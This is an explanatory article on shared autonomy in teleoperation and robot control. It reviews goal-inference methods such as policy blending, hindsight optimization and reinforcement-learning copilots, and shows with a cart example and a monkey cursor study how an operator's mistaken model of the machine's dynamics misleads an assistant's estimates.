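# Shared autonomy in teleoperation and control: when an AI should correct a human operator's wrong model of the system

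## What is shared autonomy, and how can an operator's model be wrong?

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine working somewhere they cannot reach. Distance is the usual obstacle, but Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), in *Telerobotics*, also include hazardous surroundings and very large or very small scale. In shared autonomy, a person (the operator) and software (the assistant) control a machine together. The operator gives commands, and the assistant may change them before the machine carries them out. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes this as dividing authority between the operator and the autonomous system. Shared autonomy does not require distance. For example, a powered wheelchair whose software steers around furniture shares control with the person sitting in it.

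In direct teleoperation, there is no assistant, and the machine carries out every command unchanged. The Chinese company Unitree showed such a system in November 2026. According to UA.NEWS, in *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026), sensors on the operator's arms, legs and torso pick up each movement, and a humanoid robot copies it 80 to 100 milliseconds later. Teleoperation has also become ordinary paid work. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend an eight-hour day pouring one cup of coffee over and over through a robot, to train humanoids.

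*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes direct control in remote driving as a loop over a mobile network: the vehicle sends its sensor data, the operator responds with a steering wheel and pedals, and the vehicle follows. Under shared control, the operator uses the same controls, but a controller checks each command against the obstacles and free space that the vehicle has detected. It lets safe commands through and overrides any that would cause an imminent collision or take the vehicle off the road.

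### Where the idea came from

In the 1940s and 1950s Raymond Goertz, working in American nuclear research, built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material from behind a shielded wall. Operators controlled the first ones with an array of on–off switches. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, these arms were slow and awkward to use because the operator could feel nothing. Goertz then joined pairs of arms with gears and cables, so that the far arm repeated the motion of the operator's hand. Electrical connections later replaced the cables, and with closed-circuit television the operator could sit as far away as the job required.

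An operator controlling a distant machine sees the result of each move after a delay. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan recalls that laboratory experiments had exposed this problem by 1965 and that the Surveyor lunar mission then demonstrated it in space. The operator tends to make a small move, wait to see the result, and move again. To get around this, William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967, in which the operator sets intermediate goals and the remote machine works towards them using its own sensors.

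Shared control keeps the operator involved in the fine movements, which supervisory control leaves to the machine. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where systems observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the motion to suit it. "Shared autonomy" arrived about twenty years later with ROTEX, a German robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993 and worked under a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds. Some researchers have tried to distinguish the two terms, but Hagenow and colleagues use them interchangeably because the systems they describe overlap so much.

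Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found no agreed definition of shared control. They proposed that human and robot must act at the same time, in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. Acting at the same time distinguishes shared control from traded control, where person and machine take turns. The requirement that either could do the task alone excludes stability systems in high-performance cars and aircraft when they make corrections too fast for any human. But those systems do change operators' commands, and a driver in a skid is clearly dealing with a car that no longer responds as expected, so there is a case for a wider definition that includes them.

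A separate line of work began at a US Air Force laboratory. Rosenberg (1992), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, compares a virtual fixture for a remote arm to a ruler, which helps people draw straighter lines more quickly and protects the paper if the pencil or knife slips. A virtual fixture is an artificial surface or signal that the operator feels, hears or sees while working, but that has no physical counterpart in the remote workspace. Eight people wearing an exoskeleton used a robot arm to put pegs into holes, and fixtures made of surfaces and sounds improved their performance by up to 70%. The designer of such a fixture must know beforehand where the motion should go. The fixture works without an estimate of what the operator wants or believes, so a stiff one resists a deliberate departure as firmly as a slip.

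### Why people share control with software

One reason is a shortage of inputs. A gripper that moves freely in space has six quantities to set, three for position and three for orientation, while a simple joystick supplies two. Software can set the other four. *SAPS* (2026) cites earlier systems that helped people control many-jointed arms through very limited interfaces, including electrodes implanted in the brain.

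Disability often makes the shortage worse. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), a person with quadriplegia operates a mobile robot through a wearable interface, and the assistance acts only on certain joints to protect the user's feeling of control. Assistive robotics is the largest application in the field, accounting for 49 of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed. They observe that raw commands from muscle or brain signals are usually too coarse to finish the task at all. Their review also gives a sense of how much evidence supports a typical method. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no formal user study, and the median among the others was 10.

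Delay and a poor view are the problems that come up most in remote driving. Majstorović and colleagues note that shared control doesn't remove either one. It does protect against some of their consequences, chiefly collisions.

Some machines are too fast or too unfamiliar for a person to control well. Sheridan mentions remote work in which a distant operator could not react quickly enough to avoid a collision or a dropped object. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the example of landing a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. A person struggles to control so many kinds of motion at once in an aircraft that responds in unfamiliar ways. Software can control the motion, but it may not have the information to judge a good landing place, especially if the pilot is choosing the spot with a later task in mind. The pilot has that information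 but needs the software's help to land well.

### States, commands and the internal model

Research on shared autonomy uses terms from the theory of sequential decisions. The state is everything about the machine and its surroundings that affects what happens next. The command, which most papers call the action, is what the machine receives at each moment. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the command. Since the world is seldom fully predictable, papers usually write this rule as a probability, T(s′ | s, a), which is the chance of reaching state s′ after command a in state s.

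A Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the possible commands, the dynamics, the reward and the discount factor. The reward is a number assigned to each step, high for outcomes the operator wants and low for others. The discount factor, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing a command in each state. The process is assumed to be Markov, meaning that once the present state and command are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. In shared autonomy, the reward depends on a goal that the operator knows and the assistant does not, so the assistant has to act without full knowledge of the reward.

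An operator's internal model is what they expect each command to do, though they may never put it into words. Like the real dynamics, it maps a state and a command to a next state, but it may be wrong. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) argues that behaviour which looks poor under the real dynamics can be close to optimal under the dynamics the person believes in. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may be driving in a way that would work well on a dry one. The paper also cites a classic finding from cognitive science that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, the tendency of a moving object to keep moving, when they judge how projectiles move.

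### A cart on a track

A cart on a straight, level track with negligible friction is enough to show the problem. The operator wants to park the cart at a mark using a spring-centred stick. The state is the cart's position and speed, and the command is the stick's position.

The stick sets the cart's acceleration. Pushing it fully forward accelerates the cart forward at 1 metre per second squared, pulling it fully back gives the same acceleration in reverse, and centring it gives none, so a moving cart keeps rolling at its current speed. The operator wrongly believes that the stick sets the cart's speed and that centring it stops the cart. So the operator pushes the stick forward, watches the cart approach the mark, and lets go when it gets there, but the cart rolls past. To park it, the operator needed to pull the stick back before the mark, which makes no sense to someone who thinks that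 pulling back means driving backwards.

This mistake is easy to make because the joystick may look and feel the same whether it controls speed or acceleration. Niemeyer and colleagues describe both arrangements as common, typically with the same kind of spring-centred joystick. Vehicles with thrusters, whether under water, in the air or in space, respond with acceleration, while other machines respond with speed. Acceleration control is harder to master, and people position a machine less accurately with it, because the stick changes the speed, which then changes the position.

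### Four explanations for one overshoot

We cannot tell from the overshoot alone why a cart rolled past its mark. The operator may have a wrong belief about the dynamics, as in the example. In that case, the operator made the intended movement at the intended time, so more care would only reproduce the error more exactly.

An operator can also understand the stick but be wrong about the present state, thinking that the cart is further back or slower than it is. Sheridan reports that operators very easily lose track of where a remote arm is, which way it points and how fast it is moving. Video without peripheral vision or good depth makes this worse, and so does a joystick whose position does not correspond to the arm's. A better display would help this operator but not one who misunderstands the stick. Delay can lead to either kind of error. An operator who knows about the lag but misjudges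 how far the cart has moved since the last picture is wrong about the state, while one who does not know that commands take effect late is wrong about the dynamics.

An operator who knows everything necessary may also pull back too late or let the stick slip, so that the command differs from the one they intended. Methods for inferring people's goals have usually treated errors as random departures from near-perfect control or, as Reddy and colleagues note in their paper on beliefs, as the product of particular biases in planning or attitudes to risk. Random slips scatter around the right command, but a wrong belief shifts the command in the same direction each time the same situation comes up, so an assistant that treats the belief as noise will consistently misread the operator.

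Last, the operator may have wanted the cart to go past the mark. The overshoot is then a mistake only by the assistant's standards, and correcting it would overrule the operator's decision. The same is true when the quadrotor pilot chooses an odd landing spot for a reason the software has no access to.

The question of when to correct an operator's wrong model concerns the mistaken belief about the dynamics and leaves the other three aside, though an assistant in service has to work out which of the four it faces. What makes the mistaken belief peculiar is that the operator's command, expectation and goal all come apart. When the operator centres the stick, the literal command is zero acceleration, the expected movement is an immediate stop, and the goal is a cart at rest on the mark. An assistant can respond in four ways:

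- It can obey the command, and let the cart roll on.
- It can pursue the goal it infers, and brake or reverse so that the cart comes to rest on the mark.
- It can produce the movement the operator expected, and bring the cart to a halt as quickly as the limit on acceleration allows, wherever the cart happens to be.
- It can teach the operator that the stick sets acceleration and that stopping takes a pull in the opposite direction.

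If the operator understood the stick, the same motion would satisfy the command, the expectation and the goal. With the wrong model they conflict, most sharply when the operator centres the stick well short of the mark, perhaps to stop and look around. An assistant that obeys the command lets the cart keep rolling, one that has inferred the mark as the goal drives the cart there, and one that produces the expected movement stops the cart. In each case, the assistant can also try to correct the operator's belief through teaching. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), for example, uses shared control both to coach learners and to estimate which parts of a task they would gain most from practising.

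## How does assistance based on the operator's goal work?

Goal-based assistance uses the operator's commands as evidence of where the operator wants to end up. The assistant estimates that goal and computes its own command for reaching it. When its command differs from the operator's, it needs a rule for deciding what to do, and the simplest rule is to average the two.

### Averaging the two commands

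In policy blending, the machine carries out the mixture

(1 − α)U + αP

where U is the operator's command, P is the command that would take the machine towards the predicted goal, and α is the assistant's share, between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the operator has direct control, and at α = 1 the assistant drives alone. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that a good many earlier methods fit this formula. A virtual fixture, for example, blends the operator's motion with the matching motion along a set path. A robot that takes over to finish a grasp is a blend in which α jumps from 0 to 1.

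They proposed that α, the weight on the assistant's command, should depend on how confident the assistant is in its prediction. One crude measure of confidence uses distance alone: c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Suppose D is 50 cm and a gripper is 15 cm from a cup, the predicted goal. Confidence is then 1 − 15/50 = 0.7. The operator commands 10 cm/s straight ahead, while the direct route to the cup requires 6 cm/s ahead and 8 cm/s to the left. If α equals the confidence, the gripper moves ahead at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 cm/s and left at 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 cm/s. A timid rule might cap α at 0.4, which gives 8.4 cm/s ahead and 3.2 cm/s left. A very aggressive rule might already give the assistant full control. Which rule users prefer depends on how difficult the task is and how accurate the prediction is.

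The prediction can be as simple as picking the nearest object. Dragan and Srinivasa call this "amnesic" because it ignores how the operator got there, and they prefer a method that compares the operator's route with the best possible one. Suppose the gripper has travelled 30 cm. Object A was 35 cm from the start and is now 20 cm away, so a route to A would total at least 50 cm, 15 cm more than necessary. Object B was 66 cm from the start and is now 40 cm away, so a route to B would total at least 70 cm, only 4 cm more than necessary. B is therefore the better guess, even though A is nearer. In the full version, each path has a penalty, such as its length, and the path's probability falls exponentially as the penalty grows.

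They also proved that with blending, some command from the operator will move the machine from any state, unless the assistant exactly cancels every possible command or takes full control and holds the machine still.

Even with that guarantee, blending can produce a bad command. If the operator steers left around a post and the assistant steers right, the average of the two safe plans goes into the post. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, list this as one of two main drawbacks of blending. The other is that an assistant may hardly help if it waits until it is confident of a single goal. In their experiment, people used a robot arm to reach for one of several bites of food on a plate. A method that predicted the goal before assisting was active for only 31% of the time on average, and it took 29.4 seconds to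 reach its confidence threshold. By then, most of the tedious work of turning the fork and bringing it over the plate was over.

### Helping before the goal is certain

All the bites of food were on the same plate, so the assistant could have moved the fork towards the plate without knowing which bite the operator wanted. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) turned this observation into a general method in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. They describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden from the decision-maker. Here the hidden part is the operator's goal. The assistant keeps a probability for every goal on a list and updates all the probabilities each time the operator gives a command.

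The update needs a model of how people give commands. Javdani and colleagues assume that an operator tries to keep some cost low, such as the time left before reaching the goal, but does so imperfectly. Let V_g(x) be the lowest remaining cost of reaching goal g from state x, and Q_g(x, u) the remaining cost if the operator first gives command u. The model sets

p(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

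so a command that wastes nothing is the most likely, and the probability drops exponentially as the waste grows. Bayes' rule then multiplies each goal's old probability by the probability of the command under that goal, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a cup is on the left and a block is on the right, and each has a 0.5 probability of being the operator's goal. The operator pushes the joystick left. An operator who wanted the cup would do this with probability 0.6, and one who wanted the block would do it with probability 0.2. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.30 and 0.10, so the probability that the operator wants the cup rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. A second left push with the same probabilities raises it to 0.90.

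To choose a movement, the assistant works out what each one would cost under every goal and averages those costs using the current probabilities:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, a, u)

where b(g) is the probability of goal g and a is the assistant's movement. Imagine that heading straight for an object leaves 4 seconds of work if it is the right one and 9 seconds if it is the wrong one, while moving forward between the two leaves 5 seconds in either case.

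| Probability of the cup | Head for the cup | Head for the block | Move forward | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.50 s | 6.50 s | 5.00 s | Forward |
| 0.75 | 5.25 s | 7.75 s | 5.00 s | Forward |
| 0.90 | 4.50 s | 8.50 s | 5.00 s | Cup |

The assistant helps from the start but commits to the cup only once the cup's probability passes 0.8. When no movement serves both goals, such as when the gripper is directly between them, the method works much like blending and helps more as confidence grows.

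The averaging formula is an approximation, known as QMDP or hindsight optimization, used because nobody can solve the full POMDP fast enough for continuous movement. It assumes that the goal will become known right after the next step, so the assistant never moves just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the operator keeps supplying commands and would probably dislike being steered into revealing more. The approximation is fast enough to run 50 times a second.

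The system estimates the goal from the operator's commands alone, not the robot's movements, because counting the assistant's own movements as evidence would keep reinforcing its earlier estimates. The arm adds the assistant's movement to the operator's command, so the operator's input still has an effect. In user studies, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick input than with blending, though they did not always prefer this method.

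### How a wrong internal model misleads the estimate

How wasteful a command is depends on what it will do, which Javdani and colleagues calculate from the machine's real dynamics. Their model allows the operator to be sloppy but assumes that the operator knows how the machine responds. The cart with the spring-centred stick shows what happens when that assumption is wrong.

Say the cart is moving at 2 m/s. Full braking slows it by 1 m/s every second, so it needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. One target lies 2 metres ahead and another lies 10 metres ahead. An operator who understands the stick and wants the near target has to pull it fully back at once, whereas one who wants the far target can travel another 8 metres before having to brake. An assistant might therefore assign braking now a probability of 0.9 if the goal is the near target and 0.1 if it is the far one.

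The actual operator wants the near target but expects the cart to stop immediately when the stick returns to the centre, and so does not brake. Starting from even odds, the near target gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the far target gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. After rescaling, the far target has a probability of 90%. If the operator still does not brake at the next update, that probability rises to nearly 99%.

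An operator who expects the cart to stop instantly has no reason to brake yet, whichever target they want. The lack of braking is therefore equally likely under both targets, and an assistant that knew what the operator believed would keep the odds even. This assistant did the update correctly, but the probabilities it used were wrong. The error comes at a bad time, because the cart can still stop at the near target only if braking starts now. When the operator lets go at the mark, the cart will need at least two more metres to stop, and the assistant will have treated the whole approach as evidence for the far target.

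An assistant would work better if it could detect when its estimate was wrong. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, study a related failure, in which the operator's real goal is missing from the assistant's list of possible goals. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a listed goal can seem nearly certain only because the others fit even worse. When they input a perfect path to an unlisted goal on a simulated arm, the probability of a wrong goal quickly rose to 1. A rule that set the assistant's share of control from that probability would have left the operator with none.

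Their remedy is to measure how well the best goal explains the commands in absolute terms. The assistant compares the cost of the operator's path with the cost of the best path to that goal, adjusts for elapsed time, and converts the result into a confidence score β. The operator has full control when β is below 1 and a 1/β share otherwise. In the same test, β stayed low for every listed goal and the operator kept full control.

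This check misses the cart operator's error. Coasting at 2 m/s is a reasonable way to approach a target 10 metres away, so the far target explains the operator's behaviour well and β is high. If only the near target were on the list, no goal would explain the lack of braking well, and the assistant would hand full control to the operator, who would then overshoot. Zurek and colleagues designed the score to detect new goals, and it does. But a wrong internal model can look like a different goal or an unknown one, and the assistant doesn't brake in either case.

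### Confidence without limit

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, analyzed Javdani and colleagues' algorithm from the operator's side. They made no assumptions about how people behave. Instead, they treated the assistance as part of the system that the operator has to control, and examined how it responds.

Their first finding concerns the goal estimate. If L is the logarithm of the odds of one goal against another, Bayes' rule makes each command add some amount v to it:

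L_new = L_old + v

Control engineers call this a pure integrator, whose output grows without limit under a steady input. If each command favours the cup by a factor of 3, as in the example above, the odds after ten commands are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If the operator then decides on the block, it takes ten equally clear commands to get back to even odds, and after a hundred commands towards the cup it would take a hundred. People do change their minds, but Javdani and colleagues assumed that the goal stays fixed, so their algorithm was not designed to handle this.

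The remedy that Aronson and Short propose is to let old evidence fade:

L_new = kL_old + v

with k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.75, the log odds level off at four times v, so in the cup example the odds never exceed 3⁴, or 81 to 1. Three commands towards the block are then enough to tip the balance, however long the operator had been heading for the cup. They also suggest giving extra weight to changes in the operator's input. Both ideas come from the mathematics, and the paper leaves it to later user studies to test them.

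Fading old evidence would help the cart's operator recover, but it wouldn't prevent the mistake. Each update without braking multiplies the odds of the far target by 9. With k at 0.75, those odds would level off at 9⁴, about 6,600 to 1, because at that point the old evidence fades as fast as new misleading evidence arrives.

Aronson and Short's second finding is that some movements become unreachable. The assistant picks the movement that is best on average over the goals, so it will never pick one if another is better for every goal, whatever the operator commands. In their analysis of a machine moving through open space without inertia, the goals mark out a region, which is the line between two goals or the triangle between three. When the machine is outside this region, the assistance drives it in, whatever the operator does. The machine heads for the average of the goal positions, weighted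 by the probability of each goal, so the operator can stop it anywhere inside the region, but only by shifting those probabilities. With targets at 2 and 10 metres and a 90% probability on the far one, it heads for 9.2 metres. Aronson and Short compare the experience to driving a car whose speed you can set only through the cruise control.

An operator using such a system could not stop after one metre to look around, or back up. But this result applies only to the movement the assistant itself chooses. Javdani and colleagues' robot arm adds the operator's command to that movement, so operators can push out of the region while the assistance pulls against them. Aronson and Short think the indirectness may explain why some people remain dissatisfied with assistance that makes them faster. Others learn to exploit it by deliberately steering the system's estimate of their goal.

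### Letting through whatever is good enough

The copilot that Reddy and colleagues built in 2018 learns by reinforcement learning, trying out commands and adjusting to a numerical reward. It needs no list of goals and no model of the machine or the operator. At each step, a neural network receives the sensor readings and the operator's command, then estimates the total future reward for every command the machine could carry out. Part of the reward is the same for every operator, such as a penalty for speed and tilt. The rest is a large bonus for success or penalty for failure at the end of each attempt. The sensors do not show where the operator wants to land, so the network can get the bonus reliably only by learning to infer this from the operator's commands.

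Always carrying out the command with the highest estimate would take control away from the operator. People steer by watching what their commands do, and their commands get worse if the machine keeps doing something else. The copilot therefore picks the command closest to the operator's among those that are good enough. To find these, it subtracts the lowest estimate from every estimate and keeps each command whose result is at least (1 − t) times the highest result, where t is a tolerance between 0 and 1. At t = 0 it keeps only the best command, and at t = 1 it keeps them all, so it always carries out the operator's own command.

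Suppose a spacecraft is falling too fast while the operator steers left with the main engine off. The best command scores 100 and the tolerance is 0.6, so the copilot accepts only commands that score at least 40. Every command with the engine off scores less than that. Steering left with the engine on scores 70, and firing the engine without steering scores 100. The copilot steers left with the engine on, because that keeps the steering the operator asked for and changes only the engine. Averaging would not work here, since the engine is either on or off.

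Twelve people tested the copilot in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land between two flags. After 20 practice attempts, each person made 30 attempts alone and 30 with the copilot. Reddy and colleagues had strengthened the lander's legs because the standard game was too hard for people. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less with the copilot, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). People flying with the copilot reached the landing site more often than the copilot did alone, but they also crashed more often. Players thought the copilot was good at preventing crashes, but found that it was somewhat inconsistent and steadied the lander too much, which slowed the descent.

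In the second study, four people flew a real quadrotor. They had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair, while seeing only the camera's view. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had to film. Pilots rarely reached the pad alone and consistently reached it with help. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence "mainly anecdotal" because of the small sample. The study also hardly tests the rule about the closest good-enough command, because they set the tolerance to 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the drone either obeyed the pilot completely or ignored the pilot completely. Pilots turned the camera towards the object and then let the copilot fly to the pad, which is closer to taking turns than to sharing control.

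One of the paper's simulated pilots is relevant to wrong internal models because it takes no account of gravity. It fires the side thrusters to move towards the landing site but never uses the main engine. It crashed every time on its own. With the copilot, it crashed 65% of the time and landed successfully in 6% of attempts. The copilot raised the success rate from 15% to 29% for a pilot with slow reactions, and from 15% to 24% for one that pressed wrong keys at random. Success rates remained low for all three pilots and rose least for the one that ignored gravity.

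A second comparison in the same paper is more encouraging: a copilot that had trained with the gravity-blind pilot brought it to 46%, while copilots that had trained with other pilots, or with none, managed between 0% and 10%. So an assistant can learn to help someone with a consistent misunderstanding, provided that it has practised with that misunderstanding. In a further test, with the reward adjusted to suit this pilot, the best tolerance was zero, meaning that the copilot did best when it used the pilot's commands only to work out where to land and never carried one out for its own sake. We should not read too much into this, because Reddy and colleagues meant the pilot to represent someone who might just be unwilling to do more than indicate where to land, and such a person would give the same commands as someone who misunderstood gravity.

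### Practising on simulated operators

Reinforcement learning takes far more attempts than people are willing to make, so more recent assistants practise with simulated operators. The largest such study in the air is *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2022). Its simulated pilots differed in how readily they followed the assistant, how well they judged depth, how abruptly they moved the stick and how fast they liked to fly. The drone flew at the average of the pilot's commanded velocity and the assistant's, which is policy blending with α fixed at 0.5. The assistant therefore has to exaggerate its corrections. To stop the drone when the pilot commands 0.4 m/s forwards, it has to command 0.4 m/s backwards, and it learns to do so because training includes the averaging.

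Backman and colleagues then tested the assistant on 28 people and a real drone. The pilots stood 11 metres behind the middle of a grid of nine small platforms, and lamps around the arena prevented them from judging depth by the drone's shadow. Each pilot attempted ten landings with the assistant and ten without. The assistant did not know which platform the pilot had to land on. With its help, the success rate rose from 51.4% to 98.2%, and the average landing error fell from 32.5 cm to 9.1 cm. Every pilot succeeded at least 90% of the time with the assistant, compared with 80% for the best pilot without it. The assistant stayed mostly passive until the drone was within about 1.5 metres of the platform, when the pilot's intention had become clearer.

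This is strong evidence that goal-based assistance can work with real people and real machines. It is weaker evidence that such assistance helps people with wrong internal models, because the pilots' main difficulty was seeing where the drone was. When asked about the hardest part of the task, 68% mentioned judging the drone's depth, and most of the failed unassisted landings fell short of the platform. Unlike the cart's operator, the pilots also did not have to manage acceleration, because the stick set the drone's velocity and a flight controller did the rest.

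In a simulated comparison in the same paper, the dynamics did matter. Backman and colleagues adapted Javdani and colleagues' method to the drone, and it missed the platform by 40 cm on average, against 8 cm for their own assistant and 33 cm for Reddy and colleagues' copilot. The adapted method's own model of the drone was wrong because it left out inertia, so the drone often flew past the target. The drone then drifted closer to other platforms, which raised their probabilities and pulled it further off.

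A newer system gives the assistant a narrower job. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a copilot to make small corrections to the operator's commands in tasks such as fitting a peg into a hole with less than a millimetre to spare. They trained it with a simulated operator that replayed short segments of real human commands, taken from under five minutes of recordings. Sixteen people then used the copilot on a real arm. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. The copilot raised success rates on all three tasks, by up to 30% for nut threading.

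As with the gravity-blind pilot, the copilot's performance depends heavily on the operator it practised with. In simulated nut threading, it completed 81% of the task on average with the imitation of a human operator used in its training, and 21% with a different imitation, which completed only 3% alone. Sha and colleagues also point out that their recordings show people working without help, and that people may behave differently with the copilot.

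### Diffusion models and vision-language models

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, are another way to assist without a list of goals. In training, a network learns to remove random noise from examples of good behaviour. The assistant can then add noise to the operator's plan and use the network to remove it, which pulls the plan towards the behaviour in the examples. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) uses this method to pass control of a car from a driver to software. The amount of noise determines how much control the software has, as α does in blending. A little noise preserves most of the driver's plan, and the maximum erases it and leaves the software in charge. A separate network predicts the driver's next commands and runs them through a model of the vehicle to check whether they lead to danger. This check doesn't require the driver to have foreseen the outcome, so it could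 in principle catch a driver with a wrong internal model, as long as the software's model is right.

Diffusion-based assistance is slow, because cleaning up a plan takes many passes through the network, and the result may bear little relation to what the operator asked for. *FlashBack* (2025) identifies both problems and replaces the many passes with a consistency model, a faster kind of network designed to stay close to the operator's input. Sha and colleagues found that combining a diffusion model with an operator's commands can also make a good model perform worse. One model completed 61% of the nut-threading task in simulation without an operator, but no more than 34% when steered by the commands of simulated operators, even expert ones.

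The newest assistants describe the operator's goal in words. Vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, can recognise from a scene that someone is probably making coffee, even if no designer listed that goal in advance. *Casper* (2025) uses such models to infer what an operator wants during assistive teleoperation. *I See What You Want* (2026) trains a model to describe, from a teleoperated robot's video, both the current action and the larger task it serves. When the operator hands over control, the task description becomes the instruction for a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements, and the robot continues alone.

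A model that can name almost any goal largely solves the missing-goal problem that Zurek and colleagues studied, but it can still infer the wrong goal when the operator's internal model of the machine is wrong. Video shows what the machine did, which in that case differs from what the operator was trying to make it do. For example, a cart that rolls past the near target looks on video like a cart on its way to the far one.

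Asking the operator for the goal avoids having to infer it. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the user says what they want, and a vision-language-action model makes the large reaching movements. Such models tend to fail at contact, so when the robot is about to touch something, it asks the user to step in, and the user's input then adjusts the model's movements. This succeeded more often than the model alone and took less physical and mental effort from the user than ordinary teleoperation. A spoken goal does not depend on how the user thinks the robot responds, so a wrong internal model cannot distort it. But the user still has to step in for the contact, where small movements matter most and a mistaken idea of how the arm responds can still do damage. Some goals are also hard to put into words. Javdani and colleagues (2017) argued that people often cannot state precisely where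 to set an object down or how large a bite to cut, and that having to spell out goals makes working with a robot less effective.

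## How much operator error comes from a wrong model of the system?

The clearest measurement comes from two monkeys that moved a cursor with their brain activity. About 65% of their aiming error was attributed to a wrong internal model. Studies of people also suggest that wrong models contribute to error, but they don't provide a comparable figure. Measuring the share requires knowing the system's real dynamics exactly and working out what the operator believes about them, and both are hard to do outside a laboratory.

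### Two monkeys and a cursor

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, recorded from the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps produce movement. Every 33 milliseconds, a computer counted the electrical pulses from each neuron or small cluster of neurons, about 26 in one monkey and 39 in the other. It turned the counts into a cursor velocity:

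v = Bu + b

where u is the list of counts, averaged over the last five time steps, B sets how strongly and in which direction each neuron pushes the cursor, and b is a constant. The experimenters set B and b in a short calibration, so they knew the true dynamics. The monkeys then moved the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of 16 targets around it. They succeeded almost every time, usually in under a second.

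Golub and colleagues first checked whether the monkeys predicted the cursor's movement. Brain activity took 100 milliseconds to respond to a new target in one monkey and 133 in the other, so a monkey relying only on sight would aim from where the cursor used to be. Instead, the monkeys' commands pointed most directly at the target when measured from the cursor's current position, which they could not yet have seen.

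To estimate what each monkey believed, they gave its internal model the same form as the real dynamics but let the numbers differ:

x̃ₜ = Ãx̃ₜ₋₁ + B̃uₜ + b̃

Here x̃ is the position and velocity that the monkey believes the cursor has. The calculation starts from the last cursor state the monkey could have seen and applies the equation to each command the monkey has issued since, in turn. The method assumes that the monkey aims straight at the target from where it believes the cursor is. A fitting procedure then searches for the values of Ã, B̃ and b̃ that best turn the recorded brain activity into movements towards the targets.

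Golub and colleagues tested each fitted model on trials left out of the fitting, without using the target positions to make predictions. They measured the angle by which the cursor's actual movement would miss the target, and the same angle for the movement the monkey believed it was making. The believed movement's error was smaller by 70% in one monkey and 59% in the other, or roughly 65% overall. If the cursor was off by 20 degrees on average, the believed movement would be off by about 7. On some trials the cursor wandered around the screen while the believed movement pointed steadily at the target.

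The two thirds attributed to a wrong model is a share of the skilled animals' average aiming error, not of their failures, which were rare.

### Checks on the 65%

A flexible model can fit noise, so the key check was whether the method found mismatches when none existed. In a simple example of a mismatch, a cursor's speed is the sum of two neurons' spike counts, but the monkey's internal model gives the second neuron half its real weight. Counts of 4 and 0 move the cursor at a speed of 4, and so do counts of 0 and 4, so the two cases look the same to someone watching only the cursor. But the monkey expects a speed of 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

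Golub and colleagues shuffled the part of the brain activity that did not affect the cursor, which left every cursor movement unchanged. The fitted models then no longer explained the errors. The method also failed when they fitted it to cursor movements alone. The errors under those fitted models were about as large as the actual errors, or larger.

That failure matters for teleoperation because the assistant usually has the operator's stick position but no brain recording. Methods that work from behaviour, such as Reddy and colleagues' inverse soft Q-learning, also need other information, such as what the person was trying to do. Behaviour can sometimes be enough, though. *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models* describes a method that inferred individual people's internal models from their response times as they unknowingly learned a sequence. But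 those were models of what would appear next, and a model of how a machine responds may be harder to recover.

The journal's reviewers suggested two other explanations. The first was that the monkeys knew the mapping but couldn't produce some of the brain activity it required. Golub and colleagues answered that the monkeys could move the cursor in practically any direction, with gaps typically under a quarter of a degree. The second was that the neurons' noise followed a pattern that the fitted model happened to cancel out. To test this, the researchers simulated monkeys with a correct model and the same noise as the real ones. The simulated errors were larger when measured with the fitted model than with the true mapping, the opposite of what happened with the real monkeys.

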